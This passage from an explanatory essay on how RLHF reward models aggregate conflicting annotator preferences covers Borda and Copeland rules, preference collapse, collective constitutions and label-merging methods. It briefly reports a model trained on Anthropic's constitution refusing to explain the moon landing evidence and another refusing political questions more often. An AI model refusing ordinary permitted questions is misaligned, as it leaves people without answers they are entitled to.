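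The scores also can't be set independently, because one network with shared parameters scores every response to every prompt. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the Borda result holds only for unrestricted reward functions, and that a restricted one can rank a response below another that every annotator likes less. The result can still be a good guide in simple settings. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 was worth its own number, and each option from 0.8 upwards was worth either double its number or nothing, depending on a coin flip that the model couldn't see. The learned scores were close to the Borda scores and diverged from the options' average values. The Borda formula gives the options at 0.9 and 0.4 the same score, although the first is worth more than twice as much on average.

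The distribution of candidates is the assumption that developers are most likely to overlook. A response's Borda score is its average win rate against whatever else the developer happened to sample. Let c be the share of sampled responses that resemble C, and count a comparison between two copies of the same response as a tie. Then

Borda score of B − Borda score of A = 0.5c − 0.1

so B ranks first only if c is above 20%. In the example the three responses are equally common, which puts c at a third. Suppose the developer switches to a better base model that writes a muddled answer only one time in ten. A now ranks first, and the finished chatbot starts telling people whether to quit their jobs. No annotator has changed their mind about anything. Adding near-duplicates of one response to the sample can shift the balance in the same way.

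### From a small gap to near-certainty

The reward model puts B only 0.31 ahead of A. The next stage of training can turn that into an overwhelming preference. If the base model is equally likely to write each of the three responses, the closed-form policy gives them these probabilities:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| 5 | 18% | 82% | less than 0.1% |
| 15 | 1% | 99% | less than 0.1% |

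The reward gap is the same in every row, but each additional unit of β multiplies the odds of B against A by about 1.36.

This narrowing of the policy onto a few favoured responses is known as preference collapse, and it can happen even when the reward model ranks the responses correctly. If C is removed from the example, so that annotators compare only A and B, the BT model fits perfectly, with A about 0.41 ahead. The odds of A against B in the trained policy are then 1.5 to the power of β. At β = 1 the policy produces A 60% of the time, the same as A's share of the vote, but at β = 10 it produces A 98% of the time. B almost disappears from the output, although the reward model accurately captured its 40% share of the vote.

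*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats preference collapse as the extreme case of a bias caused by the KL penalty. The penalty pulls the policy towards the base model's output probabilities rather than the annotators' vote shares. If the base model produced B 90% of the time, then at β = 1 the trained policy would produce A only 14% of the time, even though annotators preferred A 60–40.

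As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues argue that a fair model should produce responses in proportion to people's preferences. If 60% prefer one response and 40% another, the model should write the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. They show that the reward-modelling stage already meets this requirement whenever the labels fit the Bradley-Terry (BT) model, so in those cases the distortion enters later, when the developer trains the policy.

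Matching also has drawbacks. If users divide in the same way as annotators and the policy doesn't know who is asking, matching gives 52% of users the response they prefer (0.6² + 0.4²), while always writing A gives it to 60%. For a question with a correct answer, such as the painkiller dose, a model shouldn't give the minority's dose 40% of the time. Matching is more attractive for creative writing or contested opinions, where a user who asks repeatedly would benefit from seeing more than one kind of answer. A developer who wants that variety has to maintain it during policy training, because a well-fitted reward model won't preserve it.

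### Counting votes but not stakes

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score is the average, across annotators, of its percentile in each annotator's ranking of all the candidates from worst to best. How strongly an annotator feels about a response doesn't change its percentile, so the score doesn't measure how much people benefit on average.

Their college-admissions example shows how this can hurt a minority. Suppose, as they do in one illustration, that 80% of the assistant's customers have high incomes. Suppose also that each of these customers loses 1 unit of benefit when an answer spends space on the Pell Grant, while each low-income customer gains 20 units. Mentioning the grant raises the average benefit by

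0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2

But 80% of the labels favour leaving the grant out, so the reward model scores the answer without it about 1.39 higher. At β = 5, with a base model that gives both answers equally often, the assistant mentions the grant about once in a thousand answers. On these figures, mentioning the grant is better on average whenever low-income students gain more than 4 units, but the labels would have been the same whether they gained 2 units or 2,000.

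Standard reward modelling can favour an option that has neither majority support nor the greatest average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct an example with three options. The first has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. The second has a value of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and the third has a value of 2 for everyone. The first has the highest average value (6, against 2.8 and 2), and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But the reward model ranks options by their average win rate against the others, which is 0.6 for the first and 0.65 for the second, so it ranks the second highest.

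Collecting more comparisons of the same kind can't show how much people gain or lose from a response. For example, two populations might each split 50–50 over a response. In the first, half the people gain 3 units from it and half lose 1, while in the second, half gain 1 and half lose 3. The response does good on average in the first population and harm in the second, yet the labels are identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this case to prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They warn developers not to read a learned reward as a measure of average benefit.

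Ignoring stakes isn't always bad. A rule that gave extra weight to strong feelings would also give it to fanatics, and Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A system that counts everyone equally at least limits how far one intense group can push it. (It doesn't rule out manipulation, since Borda voting can still reward people for misreporting their preferences.)

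The same averaging happens when annotators' judgements conflict because they were given different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators had judged some responses on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52% of pairs, the model trained only on harmlessness in 4%, and the combined model in 25%, even though half of the combined model's labels were based on harmlessness. The combined model was 68% accurate in judging helpfulness, compared with 73% for the helpfulness model.

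In the original data, the prompts in the two parts looked so different that a combined model could predict from the prompt which standard applied and switch between them. To remove that clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. The experiment therefore shows only what happens when the standard is hidden. It also suggests a simple precaution for developers who combine datasets, which is to record the instructions behind each label and give them to the reward model.

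### The case for the default

The career question shows one advantage of the default. Everyone ranks B first or second, whereas forty per cent rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. It tends to select the compromise that no group strongly objects to and rank divisive responses lower. That is a defensible goal for a product that gives the same answers to millions of strangers. B may well be the better answer for someone whose circumstances the chatbot doesn't know.

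However, widely acceptable answers can be bland. Halpern and colleagues cite a classic criticism that Borda favors middling answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. A chatbot trained this way may set out considerations on each side of every question, even when most users want a recommendation. The tendency to compromise also depends on the sample of candidates, since B loses its lead once responses like C become rare.

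Standard reward modelling also respects unanimity in the idealised setting. If every annotator prefers B to C, then B does at least as well as C against any third response and beats C when the two are compared directly, so B has the higher Borda score.

A practical advantage is that the default needs very little information. It works with one label per pair and without any record of who gave it, which keeps costs down and protects annotators' privacy. Many voting rules would need more. Suppose half of a group ranks B over A over C and the other half ranks C over A over B. Now suppose instead that half ranks A over B over C and the other half C over B over A. Every pairwise win rate is 50% in both groups, but A is nobody's first choice in one and half the group's first choice in the other. A developer with pooled comparisons can't tell these groups apart and so can't count first choices. Siththaranjan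 and colleagues prove that among rules that award points by position in each person's ranking, Borda is essentially the only one that pairwise win rates are enough to compute. (Rules based on head-to-head majorities can use the same data, but they don't award points by position.)

The default does well when disagreement is mostly noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks responses by average benefit if people's judgments of each response vary around its average independently and in the same pattern. That assumption is plausible for tired annotators judging which of several summaries is clearest. It fails for the career question, where one response divides people far more than another, and they divide according to their views about what chatbots should do. The choice of rule matters much less where annotators nearly all agree. If 95% of them prefer A to B and A to C, A's Borda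 score is 0.95 and neither rival's can exceed 0.525, so Borda and majority vote both pick A.

### Does standard RLHF respect majorities after all?

Xiao and colleagues offer a different defence. They ask why RLHF has worked very well in practice if reward modelling amounts to Borda voting, which can reject a response that beats every alternative in a head-to-head majority vote. Such a response is called a Condorcet winner. In the career example, A is the Condorcet winner, but the default ranks it second.

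Xiao and colleagues assume that exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses, because developers rarely pay for two opinions on the same comparison. Different annotators may label different pairs. Every observed win rate is then either 0 or 1, and a response's Borda score is the share of its comparisons that it won, so a response that won all of them must come first. Under this assumption, they prove that the reward model ranks any Condorcet winner first. They also prove pairwise majority consistency, which means that if the majority preferences form a consistent ranking, the reward model reproduces it.

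The proof is sound, but "majority" has an unusual meaning here. When each pair has one label, the majority is the one annotator who labelled it. The theorem guarantees that the reward model agrees with the labels in the dataset, which can differ from what most people in the population think.

The career question shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the developer picks one annotator at random for each of the three pairs. A wins both of its comparisons, and so comes first, with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. B always beats C, so B comes first whenever it also beats A, which happens 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the reward model gives all three the same score. A therefore comes first less often than B, even though most people prefer A to each alternative. If one annotator labels all three pairs, A comes first 60% of the time,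 but the reward model then copies one person's ranking.

The assumption describes much of the InstructGPT data reasonably well, since one contractor usually ranked all the responses to a prompt. It doesn't describe datasets such as MultiPref, which has four annotators for each pair, unless the developer merges their labels first. A deeper problem is that the theorem treats each prompt in isolation, while a reward model learns from many prompts at once. Suppose the training data contains ten thousand questions much like the career question, each with one label per pair. Across these questions, direct advice beats balanced advice about 60% of the time, so a network that generalises across them will learn much as if ten thousand people had judged a single prompt. This pulls it towards Borda again, even though no single prompt has conflicting labels.

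The guarantees also apply only when the labels contain a winner or a consistent ranking to preserve. Majority preferences that form a circle, as in the 24% of cases above, are called a Condorcet cycle. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that even with three annotators, the chance of a cycle somewhere approaches certainty as the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites the same research but attributes the growth to the number of annotators. That can't be right in general for short lists, because with three responses and completely random rankings, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9% however many people vote. Single labels can also create cycles that are absent from the population's majority preferences. In the career example, the population has a consistent majority ranking of A, B, C.

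Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that, under their assumption, standard RLHF can still violate unanimity, because in a cycle all the scores are equal even though every available label on A and B favours A. They call its respect for majorities "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labelling. Their defence gives developers little reason to rely on the default for contested questions, and it has an awkward consequence for anyone trying to improve data quality. A developer who collects a hundred labels for each pair in the career example, and pools them without changing the loss, gets a much more accurate picture of what annotators think, but the reward model also becomes much more likely to rank B first.

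## Settling contested questions in writing before labelling

A developer can settle the career question, which more labels won't resolve, by writing a rule before labelling begins. Suppose the rule is that when users ask about a major decision in their own lives, the model should set out the considerations and leave the decision to them. If the developer then asks annotators which response follows the rule better, nearly all of them should pick B over A, including most of the sixty per cent who would rather read A.

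Somebody still has to choose the rule, and Halpern and colleagues point out that a list of principles itself comes from aggregating people's views. But *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can debate written principles more easily than crowdworkers' opaque choices. A written rule is also easy to revise if an AI model does the grading, because the developer can edit the text and have the model relabel the old comparisons.

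### Collective Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model compares two responses and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Its choice becomes a training label. Anthropic calls the list of principles a constitution. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tested whether the public could write one. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe each step in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

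The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants had to cast 30 votes before adding any. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each.

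The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They excluded "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot couldn't do that. A model that can send emails could report illegal activity, so a developer repeating the exercise with one would have to include that statement in the vote.

To choose among the remaining statements, Huang and colleagues used a measure called group-aware consensus (GAC). An algorithm sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they voted, and each statement receives the score

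GAC = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees × …

The algorithm found two groups, one almost twice as large as the other. Because the formula multiplies the share of each group that agrees rather than adding up votes, disagreement in the smaller group can lower a statement's score as much as disagreement in the larger one. Huang and colleagues took statements from the top of the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The last statement they included had a GAC of 0.723.

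*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right. Suppose the two camps on the career question voted on three principles:

| Proposed principle | Agree, of the 60% who rank A first | Agree, of the 40% who rank B first | Agree overall | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a recommendation when a user asks for one | 95% | 10% | 61% | 0.10 |
| Leave major life decisions to the user | 40% | 95% | 62% | 0.38 |
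| Explain the relevant considerations clearly | 85% | 95% | 89% | 0.81 |

Two of the three have majority support but fall well short of 0.723. Only the third gets into the constitution, and it doesn't cover whether a chatbot should steer people's lives. A grader applying it would probably choose B, since A doesn't explain much. The forty per cent would then get their preferred response even though the group never agreed to it. Selecting for consensus across groups protects minorities from hostile rules, but it tends to leave the most contested questions out of the constitution.

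The score depends on how many groups the algorithm finds. A statement with 85% support in every group scores about 0.72 if there are two groups and 0.52 if there are four.

Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions to the grader. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They merged the statements by hand because an idea repeated in a constitution carries more weight in training. Anthropic's own constitution, for example, uses the word "harmless" six times.

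### What the public constitution changed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, which they called the standard one. Everything else was the same, including the human labels used to train both models to be helpful. The constitutions governed only the training on harmful prompts, so the public influenced only part of the models' behaviour. About half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped, but the public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

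| Measure | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo points | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo points | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo points, which come from chess, convert wins in direct comparisons into a rating. A lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of the time, so raters barely distinguished the models on harmlessness, although the gap just reached statistical significance. (The paper's results table labels this score "harmfulness", but its text treats a higher score as better.)

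The clearest difference was on a test for social stereotypes, where the public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions, with a particularly large drop for disability. That fits the public's interest in accessibility. But only one model was trained on each constitution, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement another training run would reproduce.

The public model also explained why scientists accept that the moon landing happened, whereas the standard model refused to answer. On political opinion questions, the public model refused more often, and its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans at every point from very conservative to very liberal. This was because the representative sample of Americans who produced the model had asked for impartiality.

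None of these tests measured whether the public model followed its constitution, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. The results show that a developer can replace the constitution without losing capability, which supports the claim that written rules are easy to revise, but they are weaker evidence that the model behaves as the public voted.

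### OpenAI asks about cases instead of rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company intends its models to behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI collected the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four responses to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and compared its rankings with the participants'.

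People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure probably makes the document look somewhat better than it is, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, and the model may have relied on that training where the text was vague. OpenAI also warns that a different model might interpret the same text differently.

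OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into amendments. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes to the text and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants wanted the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI never showed participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether participants would have recognised their views in them.

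OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an AI consultancy, gives the wording of one adopted change. The Model Spec already allowed general persuasive political content. The new text clarified that this covers content for a broad audience on any topic, including a specific politician or party, as long as it doesn't exploit the traits of particular people or groups. According to the summary, many participants wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of mass targeting. OpenAI also deferred a popular request to allow erotica for adults, saying it needed more work on safeguards.

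Less than two months later, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica, and its chief executive defended the decision against public criticism (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). In Coyne's terms, participants had supplied evidence of public opinion but had no authority, and the company decided what to do and when. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt public proposals that affect its highest-ranking rules.

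Participants also judged each prompt in isolation. Someone can reasonably want persuasive political copy for their own campaign and still object to a system that produces it for every campaign. OpenAI cites this as a reason to weigh the rankings against wider social risks. The reason is fair, but it leaves the company free to decide which popular requests are too risky.

### Who decides what the documents say

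OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose changes to the Model Spec and that a group drawn from several departments approves them. The Spec contains two main kinds of rule. Hard rules, which mostly prohibit serious harm, bind everyone. Defaults apply until a user or a business building on the model asks for something else. When instructions conflict, the model follows the one with higher authority.

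The defaults cover many contested questions. Tone and length can adapt to hints in the conversation, but only an explicit instruction can override objectivity. If OpenAI treated the career question like objectivity, the chatbot might set out the considerations by default and recommend an option only to users who explicitly asked for a recommendation. This would settle the question for most users and let the rest opt out. The approach works less well when the answer affects people outside the conversation, as political persuasion does.

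In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic sets a few absolute prohibitions but mostly gives reasons and asks the model to use judgment. On divisive political topics, Anthropic asks the model to provide balanced information and, by default, keep its opinions to itself. Anthropic wrote the document and decides when to revise it.

Both companies therefore keep the final decision. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that even the weight given to each stakeholder group should be decided democratically, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advisers. They warn that technical arguments could otherwise override what the public says. They don't test such a council, and neither company's process includes one whose decisions the company must follow.

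### Having a model draft the common ground

Voting on statements works only if somebody has written a statement that people can agree on. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the Habermas Machine, a system that uses a language model to write such statements. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. The language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select a draft, the members criticise it, and the system revises it.

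Across the experiments, which involved 5,734 participants, people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, a modest preference. Groups were also less divided after the process. But a statement can win support by being vague. "Chatbots should respect people's choices while giving useful guidance" would probably please both camps on the career question, but a grader couldn't use it to choose between A and B.

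Fish, Gölz and colleagues, in *Generative Social Choice* (2023), look for several statements instead of one. They aim for a slate in which any large enough group with a shared view has a statement that represents it. With 100 people and five statements, any 20 who agree are entitled to one, so the forty per cent who put B first would be entitled to two. In a trial with US residents on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, most of the 100 people who assessed the slate felt that it represented them well. A slate shows the developer how the public is divided, including positions that a single consensus statement would blur, but somebody still has to turn the slate into a rule.

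A third approach collects the values behind people's opinions. Meaning Alignment's *OpenAI x DFT* reports a trial with 500 Americans on topics such as how a chatbot should respond to someone seeking advice about abortion. The organisers compiled what they call the "wisest" moral intuitions into a "moral graph" and report that the process helped bridge divisions. Calling some intuitions wiser than others is contestable, though, and the evidence comes from the team that designed the process.

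### When two agreed principles conflict

Even a principle that everyone accepts may not say what to do when it collides with another. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, published a real example from a study of about 1,000 people, run by OpenAI. One prompt came from a fictional manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership and asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). On average, they rated both of these positively:

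- State a clear moral objection to discriminating against women in hiring.
- Maintain a neutral, non-judgmental tone instead of scolding or applauding the user.

Two responses might both refuse to help and warn about the legal risks, with only the first adding that such discrimination is wrong. The first criterion favours the first response, but the second favours the other, at least for a reader who hears any moral objection as a judgment on the user. The criteria include no rule for which of them should prevail.

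Hitzig and colleagues have two ways of scoring responses, and neither avoids the problem. The full version adds up the criteria that a response satisfies, with each criterion contributing

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

Suppose 16 people give the moral objection an average rating of 5, while one participant writes in neutral tone as a criterion and rates it 8. Multiplied by the factor for the number of raters, the objection contributes 5 × 2 = 10 and the neutral tone 8 × 1 = 8, so the first response wins. Without that factor, the neutral tone would win by 8 to 5. A technical choice about the exponent has therefore settled a moral question, even though the participants' values are the same in both cases. Hitzig and colleagues don't claim that their formula is the best one.

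The shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. For this prompt, they are that the model should warn about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women in leadership, and avoid encouraging men-only job adverts. Both of the conflicting criteria are left out. If the two responses do equally well on these four, they tie, and the grader has no guidance on the point that divided people.

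Dropping such conflicts barely affected how well the scores predicted people's choices. In a follow-up study with 140 prompts, the full version matched the crowd's ordering of a pair of responses 75% of the time and the shorter version 76%. But each prompt had only three responses, an original and two rewrites, and these may rarely have differed on the contested point.

Constitutional AI resolves the conflict by implicit averaging, but over principles instead of annotators. In the standard method, the grader applies a principle drawn at random from the list, so conflicting principles produce conflicting labels. If the moral objection appears in three principles and the neutral tone in two, 60% of the relevant labels favour the first response and 40% the second. The reward model treats those labels as it would a 60–40 split between people. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such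 trade-offs to the model.

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues use "alignment discretion" to mean the latitude graders have when principles conflict or don't settle a case. They compare it to the discretion of judges, but judges usually have to give reasons and can face an appeal. They warn that graders may use their latitude arbitrarily, and that a model trained on their choices may fail to copy how they used it. When they examined safety datasets, they found that trained models develop their own ways of weighing the principles. A company can therefore publish principles that everybody supports and still not know how its model will act when two of them conflict.

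The best remedy is to write down how to settle conflicts between principles, as well as the principles themselves. OpenAI does this for honesty and warmth by saying that the model should be polite but shouldn't tell white lies that go against the user's interests. For the hiring prompt, a developer could require one plain sentence of objection, followed by the legal facts without a lecture. Some people who wanted neutrality would still object, but they could see that the decision had gone against them and argue for changing it.

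No set of rules can cover every possible conflict, and each exception can create new conflicts. A developer can find the worst gaps by having two groups of graders apply the same written rules to a few hundred difficult cases. Where the graders disagree, the rules need either an explicit order of priority or a worked example. If neither resolves the disagreement, the developer still has to combine conflicting labels.

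## Merging several labels into one before training

Suppose a developer pays five people to compare A with B on the career question, and three of them choose A. The standard loss takes one preferred response and one rejected response, so the developer has to decide what to do with the 3–2 vote. Developers use six procedures for this. Each is based on a different assumption about disagreement and loses some information.

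| Procedure | What a 3–2 vote for A becomes | Assumption about disagreement | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One label for A | The larger side is right, or has the right to decide | The size of the majority |
| Soft label | A with weight 0.6, B with weight 0.4 | The vote share is the thing to learn | How many people voted, and who they were |
| One training item per label | Three items for A, two for B | Every label is a vote of equal value | Who gave which label |
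| Reliability weighting | One label for the side with the more reliable annotators | There is a true answer, and some annotators are better at finding it | The views of a consistent minority, which count as errors |
| Margin scaled to agreement | One label, with a small required lead | Wide agreement means a large difference in quality | Who dissented, and how much they cared |
| Dropping contested pairs | Nothing | Contested pairs are mostly noise | Every judgment on the pair, and the fact that people disagreed |

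### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

The standard fit ranks responses by their average win rate. If the developer first replaces each vote with the majority's verdict, every pairwise win rate becomes 1 or 0, and a response's average win rate is the share of its head-to-head contests it wins. Voting theorists call this ranking method the Copeland rule. On the career question, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first.

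Xiao and colleagues prove this link and recommend the change to developers who collect several labels per pair. Their version of the loss adds up

−log σ(r(y) − r(z))

over every pair in which more than half of the annotators prefer y to z. Each pair counts once, however many people labelled it, and an exact tie drops out. The proof assumes that every annotator ranks every response and that each response can have any score, so in a real pipeline the match with the Copeland rule is only approximate.

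Merging labels by majority vote makes a narrow majority count as much as a unanimous one. With a small penalty to keep the scores finite, the fitted scores put A exactly as far above B as B is above C. Policy training then exaggerates the narrow winner's lead, which was already too large.

### How many annotators a majority needs

The Copeland result also depends on the labels reflecting the majority of the population, and small panels often miss it. If the developer draws three annotators at random, the chance that at least two of them prefer A to B is

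0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

In the remaining 35% of cases the merged label favours B. Suppose the dataset has many prompts like the career question, each with its own random panel. A network that generalises across them learns from merged labels that favour A over B 64.8% of the time, A over C 64.8% of the time and B over C every time. B still wins, with a Borda score of (0.352 + 1) / 2, or 0.676, against 0.648 for A.

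| Annotators per pair | Merged labels favouring A over B | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 0.600 | 0.700 | B |
| 3 | 64.8% | 0.648 | 0.676 | B |
| 5 | 68.3% | 0.683 | 0.659 | A |
| 9 | 73.3% | 0.733 | 0.633 | A |
| Everyone | 100% | 1.000 | 0.500 | A |

If m is the share of panels that choose A over B, A scores m and B scores 1 − m/2, so A leads only when m is above two thirds. For m to exceed two thirds, a panel needs at least five members if annotators favor A 60–40, and at least 19 if they favor A 55–45.

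A developer who merges three labels per pair may therefore describe the rule as majority voting and still get the ranking that implicit averaging would have produced. The developer can get the same merged labels as a full panel of five more cheaply by starting with three annotators and adding two more only where the first three split. Two extra votes can't overturn a 3–0 result, so pairs like B and C, on which everybody agrees, need only three labels each.

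### Keeping the proportions

A soft label replaces the single winner with the vote share. For a 3–2 vote, the loss is

−0.6 × log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − 0.4 × log σ(r(B) − r(A))

which is lowest when A scores 0.41 above B. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) is one recent method that trains on soft labels. The alternative of one training item per label puts the same comparison into the dataset five times, three times with A as the winner and twice with B. The total loss is exactly five times the expression above, so the two procedures train the same model when every pair has the same number of labels. When the number varies, as in HelpSteer2 with its three to five annotators, one item per label gives more influence to the pairs that more people judged.

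Both procedures keep the original win rates in the Bradley-Terry (BT) fit, so both rank B first. A team that switches from majority labels to soft labels to respect disagreement may find that the majority's favourite no longer ranks first.

Vote shares from small panels are also unreliable. With five annotators and a true split of 60–40 in favor of response A, the standard error of the observed share is about 22 percentage points, and all five will choose A about 8% of the time. These errors largely cancel when a network learns from thousands of similar prompts. They matter more if the developer uses the shares to identify individual contested pairs.

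In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) found that a more sophisticated way of combining answers helped more when people had more options to choose from. They asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, to be answered on an 11-point scale, and used the answers of up to 20 of them to predict how the other 19 had answered. The simple method adjusted the observed proportions towards a prior guess. The sophisticated method used a model that had learned from earlier questions how individual answers relate to the overall distribution. When the researchers reduced the answers to two options, the sophisticated method hardly helped. With five options it needed about 44% fewer people to match the simple method, and with eleven about 54% fewer.

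Kagrecha and colleagues attribute the pattern to the information that averaging discards. To estimate how many people would give a rating of 2 or lower, the simple method uses only whether each person's rating was 2 or lower, not the rating itself. When there are only two options, a label contains no further information to discard. Plain vote shares are therefore about as good as more elaborate methods for ordinary pairwise labels, and a developer with money to spend would do better to let annotators say how strongly they prefer a response. However, the study predicted opinions rather than training reward models, and every participant answered every question, which rarely happens in preference datasets.

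### What merging does to trained models

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on reward models. They trained Bradley-Terry (BT) reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, once on merged labels and once with every label as a separate item. They tested the models on at least 500 new pairs from each dataset. The figures below are the average probability that a model gave to whichever response it preferred, so 0.5 means no preference.

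| Test pairs | MultiPref, merged | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, merged | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Annotators diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Each response had someone who significantly preferred it | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

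The model trained on merged MultiPref labels was most confident on the pairs that divided annotators most sharply. A second model, trained on all the labels, was less confident, but by about the same amount everywhere. Its average score on MultiPref was 0.669 for pairs where annotators agreed and 0.663 for pairs where they diverged, so its scores still didn't separate the two.

A likely reason is that the votes cover only pairs in the training data. For a new pair, the model has to predict disagreement from the text alone, and learning to output a single score doesn't require it to learn the features that divide people. Zhang and colleagues had more success with models that predict a spread of scores for each response. Keeping all the labels also slightly lowered the share of individual judgments that the model predicted correctly on MultiPref, from 66.3% to 64.8%.

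A second experiment found a larger benefit from keeping every rating. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and they disagreed on about 85% of them. The researchers built five training sets from the toxicity ratings. One kept every rating, and the others kept the majority rating, the average, the first rater's rating, or only the responses on which all raters agreed. They fine-tuned seven language models on each set with DPO. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did.

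The gain from training on all ratings is a relative figure, and part of it may come from having more data. The full set had 5,475 ratings, while merging leaves at most one per response, or less than a third as many. Participants also rated responses individually rather than comparing pairs, so the result doesn't carry over directly to pairwise votes. The outcome depends on whose standard defines toxicity, since men in the study rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Ali and colleagues show that the choice of merging procedure can noticeably change a finished model, but their experiment is weaker evidence that the model trained on all ratings represents people's disagreements better.

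In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found no such benefit from soft labels. They used HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts, each labelled by three annotators as hate speech, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on some of the test posts, and in 43% of those cases they disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or offensive. A classifier trained on majority labels was right on 80% of the unanimous posts and 58% of the contested ones. Training on soft labels gave practically the same results. A third version learned a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged them. It did slightly better on unanimous posts but worse on contested ones (54.5%).

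Soft labels did lower the classifier's average confidence on errors at the boundary between hateful and offensive, to 0.65 from 0.71 with majority labels. The annotator-by-annotator version averaged 0.50. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that developers have to fix the problem in the annotation task's design, for example by replacing the two categories with a graded scale of harm.

Their results are weak evidence about reward models, which they did not test. The classifiers were versions of BERT, a much older and smaller kind of language model, and sorted single posts into fixed categories. The accuracy figures also treat one label per post as correct. When three annotators split 2–1, another three might well have split the other way, so no model could predict the majority label on contested posts as reliably as on unanimous ones. Some of the 22-point drop would therefore occur with any training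 method.

### Asking for a bigger lead where people agree

A margin keeps the single label but changes how far apart the scores should be. The loss for each pair becomes

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m)

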